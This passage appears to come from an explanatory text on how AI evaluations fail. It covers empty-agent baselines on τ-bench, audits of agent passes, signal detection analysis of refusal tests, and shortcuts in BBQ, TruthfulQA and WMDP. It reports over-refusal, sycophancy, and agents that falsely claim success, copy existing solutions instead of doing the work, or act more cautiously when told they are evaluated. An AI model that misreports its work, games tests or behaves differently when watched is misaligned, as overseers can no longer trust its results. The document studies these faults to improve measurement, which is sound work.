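Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

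Doing nothing is a default here, and it is also the correct response to the forbidden requests. That makes them congruent items, so repeating them doesn't help show whether an agent did the work. These tasks also make other agents' scores hard to interpret. If 38% of tasks reward inaction, an agent that scores 60% overall may have passed anywhere from 35% to 97% of the remaining tasks.

When Zhang and colleagues rechecked the 115 retail tasks in 2026, an empty run still passed five of them (4%).

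A faulty scorer can also reward inaction when the task requires an output. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from another benchmark, WildClawBench, that asks for a summary of a book chapter. Claude Opus 4.8 read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check flagged the empty submission as invalid, but the scorer gave it full marks. This was one of 105 WildClawBench runs that the researchers picked because they looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

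### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues used such cases to build the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. A benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. It has *outcome validity* when the scorer records a success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

The WildClawBench summary fails on outcome validity. A question in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, fails on it too. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge model accepted it.

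In the τ-bench tasks where the agent should refuse a request, the fault could be in the task or in the scoring. If the agent only has to leave the ticket unchanged, the empty agent succeeded without knowing any airline rules, so the task is at fault. If the agent also has to tell the customer that the request is refused, the empty agent failed and the scoring wrongly passed it. The two faults need different fixes, because requiring a reply would catch the empty agent but would still pass an agent that politely refuses every request.

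Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Such flaws can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

Developers rarely compare their scorers with human judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related systems, and 26 of them, including the τ-bench paper, reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportion may not hold for the field. A fixed scoring rule such as τ-bench's produces consistent verdicts, but they can still be wrong.

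### Baselines to run

Under the checklist, developers should report how trivial agents score. An empty agent is the easiest to run because it needs no model. Developers can use the list of tasks it passes to identify which ones to repair.

Testers can use a random agent to measure how often luck is enough to pass, but they have to randomise the choice being tested. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) is a benchmark of 90 robot tasks that test memory. A random policy that couldn't see the scene scored zero on 89 of them, so random movements almost never succeed. But a robot that handles objects well and remembers nothing could still pick the right object by luck. On seven tasks with a fixed set of candidates, such a robot would average 35.3 successes in 140 attempts if it chose at random and never fumbled. The benchmark's reference model succeeded 33 times. Its successes on these tasks are therefore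 no evidence of memory, even though the random policy scored zero.

Testing a simple script can show that the software around a model is completing the task. Zhang and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, which asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software handled retries, duplicates and submission, while the scorer checked the form of the submission instead of its contents. An empty data file scored 65 when its accompanying documents were in order, and invented records scored the same as correct ones. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and compared the submissions with the true records, eight models' averages ranged from 0% to 97%.

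The closest equivalent of a partial-input test is to withhold the decisive file or tool result from the agent. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports such a test of three agents in 43 cases. Without the decisive record, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that should have supplied it. The agents had evidently usually looked for the evidence, but the logs don't establish that they noticed it was missing before they acted.

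As with missing passages and images, an agent that succeeds without the decisive record may still use it when it is available. But a model taking a reading test has to answer, whereas an agent can usually stop or ask for help, so acting without the record is often a fault in itself.

### Pairing refusals with requests the agent must carry out

Testers can counterbalance agent tasks as they do questions, by pairing each request the agent should decline with a nearly identical one it should carry out. Suppose an airline refunds its basic fare only if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking. At 3 p.m., a customer writes that they booked a flight yesterday, can't travel and want a refund. The two versions of the task differ only in the booking time recorded in the database.

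| Version | Booking record | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Basic fare, booked at 8 a.m. yesterday (31 hours ago) | Database unchanged, and the agent tells the customer that it can't refund the ticket |
| Refund | Basic fare, booked at 10 p.m. yesterday (17 hours ago) | Booking cancelled, fare returned to the customer's card, nothing else changed |

Four simple agents would score as follows:

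| Agent | Decline version, checking only the database | Decline version, checking the reply too | Refund version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses every request | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds every request | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Checks the booking time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the agent that checks the booking time passes both versions. The tester can also put the two pass rates into the earlier formula for the evidence-use rate, but should first score the agent's decision separately from its execution. An agent that correctly decides to give a refund but sends it to the wrong card has used the evidence, even though it failed the task.

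*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this design to a whole benchmark. The two versions in each pair differ in one respect, either the instruction, the data or the tools. An agent that always acts scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, and one that always refuses does the reverse. The paper attributes any difference in behaviour within a pair solely to that one change. That claim is too strong if the agent attempts each version only once, because some of the difference could be variation between runs.

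### What a trajectory can and can't show

A *trajectory* is the log of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. In the refund pair, it shows whether the agent opened the booking record before deciding. If the agent refused without seeing the booking time anywhere, the refusal can't have depended on it. Opening the record is much weaker evidence that the refusal did depend on the booking time, because an agent might routinely open every customer's record and then refuse regardless of what it contains.

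Checking an agent's steps catches many failures that its final reply doesn't show. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, scoring only the reply overstated the success of four systems by about 11 percentage points, compared with also checking their actions and the final state. But checks on steps can be too strict. An agent that finds the booking time in a confirmation email shouldn't fail because the tester expected it to open the database record.

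As with questions, a stronger test of whether the agent used the record is to change the record and rerun the task. *From Evidence to Action* did this in 22 cases, editing a field so that the agent should no longer act. The share of runs in which the agents acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. This shows that the record often affected the decision, which logs of the original runs could not have established.

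The altered record must also agree with everything else the agent can see. If the database now gives 10 p.m. but the confirmation email still gives 8 a.m., the test measures which source the agent trusts. Timing also matters, because an agent can't ignore evidence it had no chance to see. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines tests that plant faulty information in τ-bench tasks, tracks whether the evidence against a false fact arrived before the agent first relied on that fact.

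### Re-examining recorded passes

Several audits in 2026 checked how agents had achieved the successes that benchmarks credited to them. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They checked whether the agent followed the company's rules, described those rules and the customer's data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's requests and questions. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the passes broke at least one of these requirements. The models had originally passed 18% to 58% of tasks on all four tries, but this fell to between 2% and 24% when passes that broke a requirement were counted as failures.

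These figures cover a wide range of faults. An agent that makes the right refund but misstates a rule may still have used the decisive record. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. The researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand and found flaws in τ-bench itself, such as quirks of the simulated customer that led to accidental successes.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They reran the original scorer on the saved output, repeated the task five times, looked for evidence that the agent had done the work, and compared the agent's final report with what had happened.

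| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Left after rescoring and repetition | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

The agents may still have earned the other passes. The first check also rejects a pass if the researchers couldn't rerun its scorer. The repetition check rejects any task whose result changes between runs, so it can't tell a lucky pass from a slip on another run, as with repeated questions. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed the repetition check, more than failed any other.

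Searching for the work behind an answer gives more direct evidence of whether the agent earned it. On Agents' Last Exam, the researchers found no traceable computation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes, but behind only 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. They also tested the method by planting correct answers in runs that it had cleared. The method caught 36 of 38 planted answers when nothing in the run accounted for them, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code printed them. An agent could therefore hide a fabricated answer by writing a program that prints it.

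False claims of success were also common. Across 97 tasks, including ones the agents failed, the researchers confirmed 17 by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method doesn't show whether the agents knew the claims were false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges are poor at detecting such claims, so testers should compare the claims with the final state.

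Shao and colleagues audited 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research tasks, for reliance on information the test should have withheld. They judged that 67% had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Their automated judge missed 9 of 38 such cases in a human-labelled sample, so the true share could be higher.

### Does it matter how the agent succeeded?

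One could object that users care only about the outcome. A customer who receives the right refund has no reason to ask whether the agent read the booking record. This objection is reasonable if the scorer checks everything the user cares about and the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of the user's own, because the pass rate then predicts the user's results, however the agent achieves them.

The first condition often fails. The empty agent left the airline's database correct but didn't answer the customer. OSWorld's scorer checks only the parts of the system relevant to the task, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass. Developers can fix much of this by checking more of the outcome.

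They can't fix the second condition in the same way, because an unearned pass doesn't predict how the agent will do on different cases. An agent that refuses every refund is right 38% of the time at an airline where 38% of requests are ineligible, but only 5% of the time at one where 5% are. An agent that checks the booking time can do equally well at both airlines.

Some shortcuts exist only in the test. In one task that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task's identifier referred to the public code change that had already added the feature, and the agent found that change and copied it. The result would have satisfied a user who wanted that feature, but the agent couldn't build a new feature this way because there would be no earlier change to copy.

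## Refusal, truthfulness and bias tests

An AI model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful ones. Like the airline agent that does nothing, it succeeds because its default response is always the correct one. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show whether a model responded to the harm in the requests or would have refused anything. Tests of social bias and truthfulness have a similar weakness, because a model that answers "can't tell" or "no" by default can also be marked correct.

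### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Each unsafe prompt changes a safe one as little as possible, so that killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. Other safe prompts are about gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. A model will refuse both versions if it reacts to alarming words, and answer both if it always complies.

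The first results showed why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts: a model that looks better on one kind can look worse on the other. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested.

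*OR-Bench* (2024) has the same two parts on a larger scale. As evidence that its harmful prompts work, it reports that they rank models almost exactly as an older set, AdvBench, does (rank correlation 0.991). This agreement shows that the two sets measure the same thing, but not that they measure judgement about harm, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on both.

### Separating discrimination from strictness

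A model with a higher refusal rate on harmful requests may be better at telling them from benign ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as those of eyewitnesses, separates the two. A refused harmful request counts as a *hit*, and a refused benign request as a *false alarm*. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

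d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.64.

The theory assumes that the model assigns each request a degree of apparent harmfulness. These degrees form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for benign requests and one for harmful ones, and the model refuses every request above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones. The *criterion* is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres, and a negative value means that the model leans towards refusing.

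Here are two invented models, along with one that refuses all of XSTest's prompts:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| B | 99% | 70% | 1.80 | −1.43 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | about 0 | −2.84 |

Model B looks safer on a test of harmful requests, but model A distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones better. If model A were strict enough to refuse 99% of harmful requests with the same d′, it would refuse about 56% of benign ones, compared with model B's 70%. The last row needs a small correction because z(100%) is infinite. Testers usually add 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each request total, which gives a d′ of −0.07.

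The theory doesn't determine where the threshold should be. As with penalties for wrong answers, the choice depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

A simpler measure is the evidence-use rate, A_c + A_i − 1. If refusing is the default, harmful items are congruent and benign items are incongruent, so the rate becomes H − F, which is 65% for model A and 29% for model B. Both this rate and d′ put model A ahead, but the evidence-use rate assumes that the model either identifies the type of request or falls back on a habit, while d′ assumes that apparent harm varies along a continuous scale.

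The difference matters when a developer makes a model stricter. If the sliding scale is right, making model A refuse 99% of harmful requests leaves d′ at 2.17 but cuts H − F from 65% to 43%. If recognise-or-guess is right, the same change leaves H − F at 65% but raises d′ to 2.74, even though the model has become no better at recognising harm. A tester can find out which assumption fits by measuring the model at several levels of strictness and checking whether d′ or H − F stays constant.

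### Stricter instructions, similar discrimination

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied strictness by giving 13 models 72 system prompts. Some prompts told the model to prioritize refusing harmful requests, and others told it to prioritize direct answers, ask for clarification or offer safe alternatives. Ten of the models answered 600 harmful and 250 benign requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

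The prompts mostly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with those that favoured refusing. It fell for every model. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, that change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of benign ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models stricter, but d′ rose only from 2.36 with vague prompts to 2.41 with the most detailed ones. So if a model refuses more harmful requests after a developer rewrites its system prompt, it has probably become stricter rather than better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, unless its responses to benign requests indicate otherwise.

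The study is less useful for comparing leading models. It gives a d′ of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but each of these models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models share are harmful, so a single request can change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

The scoring also counts only a plain refusal as a hit. A model that turns down a harmful request and suggests a safe alternative gets a miss, which lowers its d′ for behaviour that many developers want. The labels are not very reliable either. A small Llama model assigned most of them without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 responses from the three leading models. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

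Even with perfect scoring, d′ would depend on the prompts as well as the model. Röttger and colleagues' figures for the full XSTest give GPT-4, a model from 2023, a d′ of about 3.9, higher than GPT-6 Astra's in the later study. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 is better at recognising harm, because the two studies used different requests and scoring. Testers can raise d′ by choosing harmful and harmless requests that are easy to tell apart, such as requests for bomb-making instructions and soup recipes.

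Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models the prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated. Jordan also separated the models' own refusals from requests blocked by a provider's separate filter. Both matter when choosing a product, but someone studying the model itself should exclude the filter's blocks.

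In this range, small differences in the rates look large in d′. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, gives a score of 99.78% on harmful requests and a refusal rate of 0.23% on benign ones. Treating the first figure as a hit rate gives a d′ of about 5.7. If the model had refused only 0.05% of benign requests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its d′ would have been about 6.1. That increase comes from 18 fewer refusals per 10,000 benign requests, so it is better to report both rates and the number of prompts, with d′ as a supplement.

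### Why one safety score misleads

Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if most of them reward refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is purely a test of over-refusal, so a model can raise its average by refusing more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

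The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the results. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so a model's refusals do little to predict whether it will repeat a popular myth.

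The third factor is harder to interpret. It mainly reflects scores on AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching responses for certain phrases. Scores on the two may be correlated partly because some models word their refusals in ways that the search misses.

Abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Signal detection theory gives a way to read those numbers. Rearranging its two formulas gives

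z(H) = d′/2 − criterion

−z(F) = d′/2 + criterion

The first line describes success on harmful requests and the second on benign ones. Better discrimination raises both, while a stricter criterion raises the first and lowers the second. If models differed only in discrimination, the correlation would be +1, and if they differed only in criterion, it would be −1. A correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 implies that the variance of the criterion is about five to eight times that of d′/2. This estimate is rough because it assumes that discrimination and criterion are unrelated and that each carries over from one benchmark to another. Still, models appear to differ on these harmful-request tests mostly in how readily they refuse.

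Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench makes the average more coherent. After the reversal, 25 well-chosen items predicted the models' ranking on the full average with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But this average gives credit for refusing benign requests, so it measures strictness well but safety poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

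Safe behaviour can also depend on whether a model recognises a test. When the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, estimated refusal ability rose by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale, though the instruction to be cautious may explain much of the increase.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even one refusal benchmark measures a single attribute in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of its datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of these, the 81 models had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

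HarmBench mixes three kinds of request. Standard items ask directly for something harmful, contextual items put the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text such as song lyrics. A formula with a separate ability for each kind predicted the models' results much better than a formula with a single ability. Copyright was the most distinct of the three. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with those for the other two kinds, which correlated at 0.79 with each other.

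Copyright items differ from the other two kinds because a model that never memorised a song can't reproduce the lyrics, so it passes even if it would have complied. Those two kinds also differ slightly from each other, since separating them still improved predictions a little after the researchers removed the copyright items.

Combining the three kinds of item can make developers' models look different on individual items. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 of the 398 items favoured one company's models by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models on ability within each kind of item, only one such item remained. The researchers say this matching may have hidden some real differences, but the 13 items are weak evidence that the companies' models differ.

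### Whether guessing parameters help

A model could pass a refusal test by luck, even though the test has no answer options to guess from. It could misunderstand a harmful request or give an answer too muddled to be dangerous, or a lenient judge could pass it when neither has happened. The 3PL's lower limit, *c*, might account for such passes.

In practice, the 3PL's guessing parameter adds little. On all eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, no formula richer than the 2PL scored best on the BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The even simpler one-parameter formula scored best on seven of them. On the AIC, which has a milder penalty, the 3PL scored best only on HarmBench, where the researchers suggest that a lenient judge may have created a minimum pass rate.

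Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench results seem at first to support the lower limit much more strongly. They hid a fifth of the results and tested how well each formula predicted them. *Log-loss* is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the formula gave to the actual result, so lower is better.

| Formula | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
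| One ability, one-parameter | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, 3PL | 0.261 | 77% |
| Three abilities, 2PL | 0.258 | 77% |

The 3PL, which adds a guessing parameter to the 2PL, has a log-loss of 0.322, slightly better than the 0.330 of the one-parameter formula, which has no guessing parameter. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the 2PL, whose log-loss is 0.470, because most of the 3PL's apparent advantage there comes from a poor fit of the 2PL. The one-parameter formula is the 2PL with every item's discrimination set to the same value, so a properly fitted 2PL should match the training data at least as closely. But the published AIC figures imply a log-loss on the training data of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the one-parameter formula, so the fitting procedure must have missed much better values for the 2PL.

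Even this gain may not come from guessing, because a lower limit can make up for an ability that the formula leaves out. Suppose 100 models comply with every harmful request. When asked for a song's lyrics, 40 reproduce them and fail, while the other 60 never memorised the song and pass. Stricter models refuse and also pass. On a single scale of refusal, the pass rate on this item never falls below 60%, even among the models that refuse least, so the 3PL sets *c* at 0.60. No model guessed, and the same 60 would pass on every try. A formula with a separate ability for copyright items can explain those passes without the lower limit.

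The three-ability results fit this explanation. With separate abilities for the three kinds of item, adding guessing parameters made predictions slightly worse (0.261 instead of 0.258). A high *c* on a safety item is therefore a reason to read the item and look for other ways a model could pass it, but it doesn't justify subtracting lucky refusals from a score.

### Bias tests with a "can't tell" option

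*BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias, builds the conflict between evidence and default into its items. Each has a short context, a question and three answers, one of which is that the context doesn't say. Here is an invented item of the same kind:

> A 24-year-old and a 79-year-old started a computer repair course on the same day.

Who kept asking the teacher for help?

| Version | Added sentence | Key | Model that follows the stereotype | Model that always says "can't tell" |
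|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | None | Can't tell | Wrong | Right |
| Clear, fits the stereotype | The older student asked every day, and the younger one never did. | The 79-year-old | Right | Wrong |
| Clear, contradicts the stereotype | The younger student asked every day, and the older one never did. | The 24-year-old | Wrong | Wrong |

"Can't tell" is the equivalent here of a refusal in a safety test. A model that always gives this answer scores perfectly on the ambiguous versions without weighing any evidence, and only its errors on the clear versions reveal this.

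BBQ's bias score measures the direction of the answers:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "can't tell") − 1

The bias score runs from −1, when every answer other than "can't tell" goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one follows it. For ambiguous items, testers multiply the score by the error rate, because a bias that shows up more often does more harm. If a model says "can't tell" on 80 of 100 ambiguous items, follows the stereotype on 15 and goes against it on five, its score is 0.5, and multiplying by the error rate of 0.2 reduces it to 0.1.

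A bias score should be reported with accuracy. With equal numbers of both kinds of clear item, a model that reads every context scores zero, and so does one that picks a person at random. The score is also undefined for a model that always says "can't tell", because the denominator is zero. *MASCRDM* (2026) avoids this by keeping the denominator at one or more, but this gives such a model the lowest possible score on clear items, as if it had contradicted the stereotype every time.

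Accuracy alone is no better. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) notes that a low score on clear items may reflect poor comprehension, because it doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype. It is more useful to compare accuracy on clear items whose correct answer agrees with the stereotype with accuracy on those whose correct answer contradicts it. BBQ's original results showed higher accuracy on the first kind. If a model got 96% of the first kind right and 88% of the second, the evidence-use formula would give 0.96 + 0.88 − 1, or 84%. This is a lower limit, because a model that falls back on "can't tell" is wrong on both versions. The eight-point gap shows that the model's errors other than "can't tell" lean toward the stereotype.

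A model may also favour a group's name whatever the question. To detect this, BBQ-style tests ask both a negative question, such as who needed help, and a non-negative one, such as who needed none. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India, counts an ambiguous item as stereotyped only if the model picks the stereotyped group for the negative question or the other group for the non-negative one. A model that names the 79-year-old both times is responding to the words "79-year-old", so its answers are weak evidence of what it associates with age.

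### Changing the user's opinion

Sycophancy tests check whether a model defaults to the user's view. When the user is right, the model's answer alone doesn't show whether it called a claim true because the claim is true or because the user seems to believe it. The usual remedy, according to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), is to write matched prompts that change the user's stance but keep the task the same.

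A good model changes its answer in an evidence pair but should usually keep it in an opinion pair, so a model that ignores everything it reads will pass the opinion pair. Testers can prevent this by varying the opinion and the evidence separately. In the museum example, the conservator reports either new salt or none, and the user thinks the staff should either keep the cannon in the tank or dry it.

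| Model | Right, out of four versions | Answer changes with the opinion | Answer changes with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 4 | No | Yes |
| Follows the user | 2 | Yes | No |
| Always says to keep it in the tank | 2 | No | No |

In another common test, the tester asks a question and then challenges the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The effect on accuracy depends on which answers flipped. If a model gets 80 of 100 two-option items right and then flips 46 answers, spread evenly over right and wrong ones, its score falls to about 52. If the 46 include all 20 wrong answers, its score falls only to 74. Some answers would also have changed if the tester had just repeated the question, so the test needs a control run without the challenge.

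The same paper also reports that models' sycophancy rates differ substantially depending on whether the user expresses a view as a question or an assertion. Both members of an opinion pair should therefore use the same form.

A model isn't always wrong to move towards the user's opinion. A user who has inspected the cannon has information that the model lacks, and the model should give it some weight. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if there is a cue from the user, a shift towards it, and a loss of accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. An opinion pair measures only the shift. For a factual test, the simplest way to establish the loss is to use items whose answers the passage settles, so that the user's opinion adds no information.

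Counting flips also misses smaller concessions. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a hopeful boss that there is still a chance. Asking for probabilities, as in the tests of graded evidence, would catch some of these concessions. However, the paper warns that the probability a model gives when asked may not match the confidence it conveys in ordinary prose, which is what most users see.

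### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions written so that the default answer would be wrong. Some people answer them falsely because of a misconception, and models were expected to repeat falsehoods common in human writing. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

If the familiar belief is nearly always wrong, however, a model can do well by denying it. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers in the current two-option version begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The true answers also contain more hedging and are slightly longer. A simple classifier that used six such features, without seeing the questions, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Balanced pairs would avoid rewarding denial by including surprising claims that are true.

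An older multiple-choice version had a different weakness. It paired one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. Because only one answer was correct, a test-taker could rule out options that meant the same thing and look for one that differed. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

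In response, the benchmark's designers released the two-option version and argued in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that past results were probably valid. Their evidence was that nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer lists, even though any model that exploited the extra options should have done better with the longer lists. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time with two options and only about a fifth of the time with five or six.

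Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. If it guessed randomly on the rest, it would score 80% on the new version and about 68% on the old one. If the shortcuts let it answer 45% of the unknown questions correctly on the old version, it would score 78% there, still below its 80% on the new version. The comparison is therefore good evidence against very heavy use of the shortcuts, but it does not rule out moderate use.

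Removing the paraphrases didn't remove the other cues. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, it scored 83% on the two-option version. Some of that score may reflect legitimate knowledge, because many options are full statements that a model can judge true or false without the question. The 68.9% from counting negations and words is clearer evidence of a flaw, since counting them requires no knowledge of the subject.

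*Judging by the Cover* describes an attempt to repair the test by removing the pairs that helped the classifier most. The classifier's score fell to 52.2% on the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs. Rankings of 14 open models on the reduced and full sets were similar, with a correlation of 0.915. As before, the ranking could be stable even if all the models used the cues, and a stronger model could still find cues beyond the six features.

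The researchers also had a language model write questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer sounds cautious and the true one is a flat assertion. A second model and then a person checked the questions, and the researchers used 131 of them to test nine kinds of classifier trained on TruthfulQA. One based on Llama 3.2 3B got only 27% right, far below chance, so it had evidently learned to go by style. Training it on the repaired set raised its score to 45%. These classifiers were small models trained to spot true answers. A leading model that takes the test without such training may behave differently, and giving it the reversed questions would test this directly.

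Hallucination tests can have even stronger cues. On HaluEval QA, which asks whether an answer is made up, a score based on the same six features was higher for a true answer than for a false one in 97% of random pairings, mainly because of the answers' length.

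## Tests of dangerous biological and cyber knowledge

Testers can't publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they test related knowledge that is harmless in itself. The best-known such test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote its 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity.

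Companies treat a high WMDP score as a sign that a model might help someone cause serious harm. Researchers also use the test to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge, either by filtering it out of the training data or by *unlearning*, which alters a finished model to make it lose the knowledge. They treat a lower score as a sign of success. Some still rely on plain accuracy, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does for a new unlearning method.

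A model that knows nothing about the subject can use shortcuts to score well above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If researchers have successfully removed the knowledge from a model, the same shortcuts make the removal look incomplete.

### Early signs of shortcuts

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions. Gemma-2b-it, the small Google model it studied, scored 44%, barely more than anyone could score by always picking the longest option without reading the questions. If the model guessed at random when it didn't know the answer, the classical correction for guessing gives an estimate that it knew 25% of the answers. If it instead picked the longest option whenever it was stuck, the estimate is about 3%.

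Farrell and colleagues wanted to test unlearning only on questions the model could really answer, so they kept the 172 that it got right in all 24 possible orders of the options. This rules out luck and a preference for certain letters, but not cues in the options' content. When they showed the model the options without the question text, it still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20 orders. It also tended to choose options such as "All of the above", which are usually correct in this test.

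The cyber questions may have a similar problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 of them after an attack on an unlearned model. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eleven, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, some of the accuracy gain came from restoring a habit of picking long answers rather than from recovering knowledge.

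### The robust subset in Deep Ignorance

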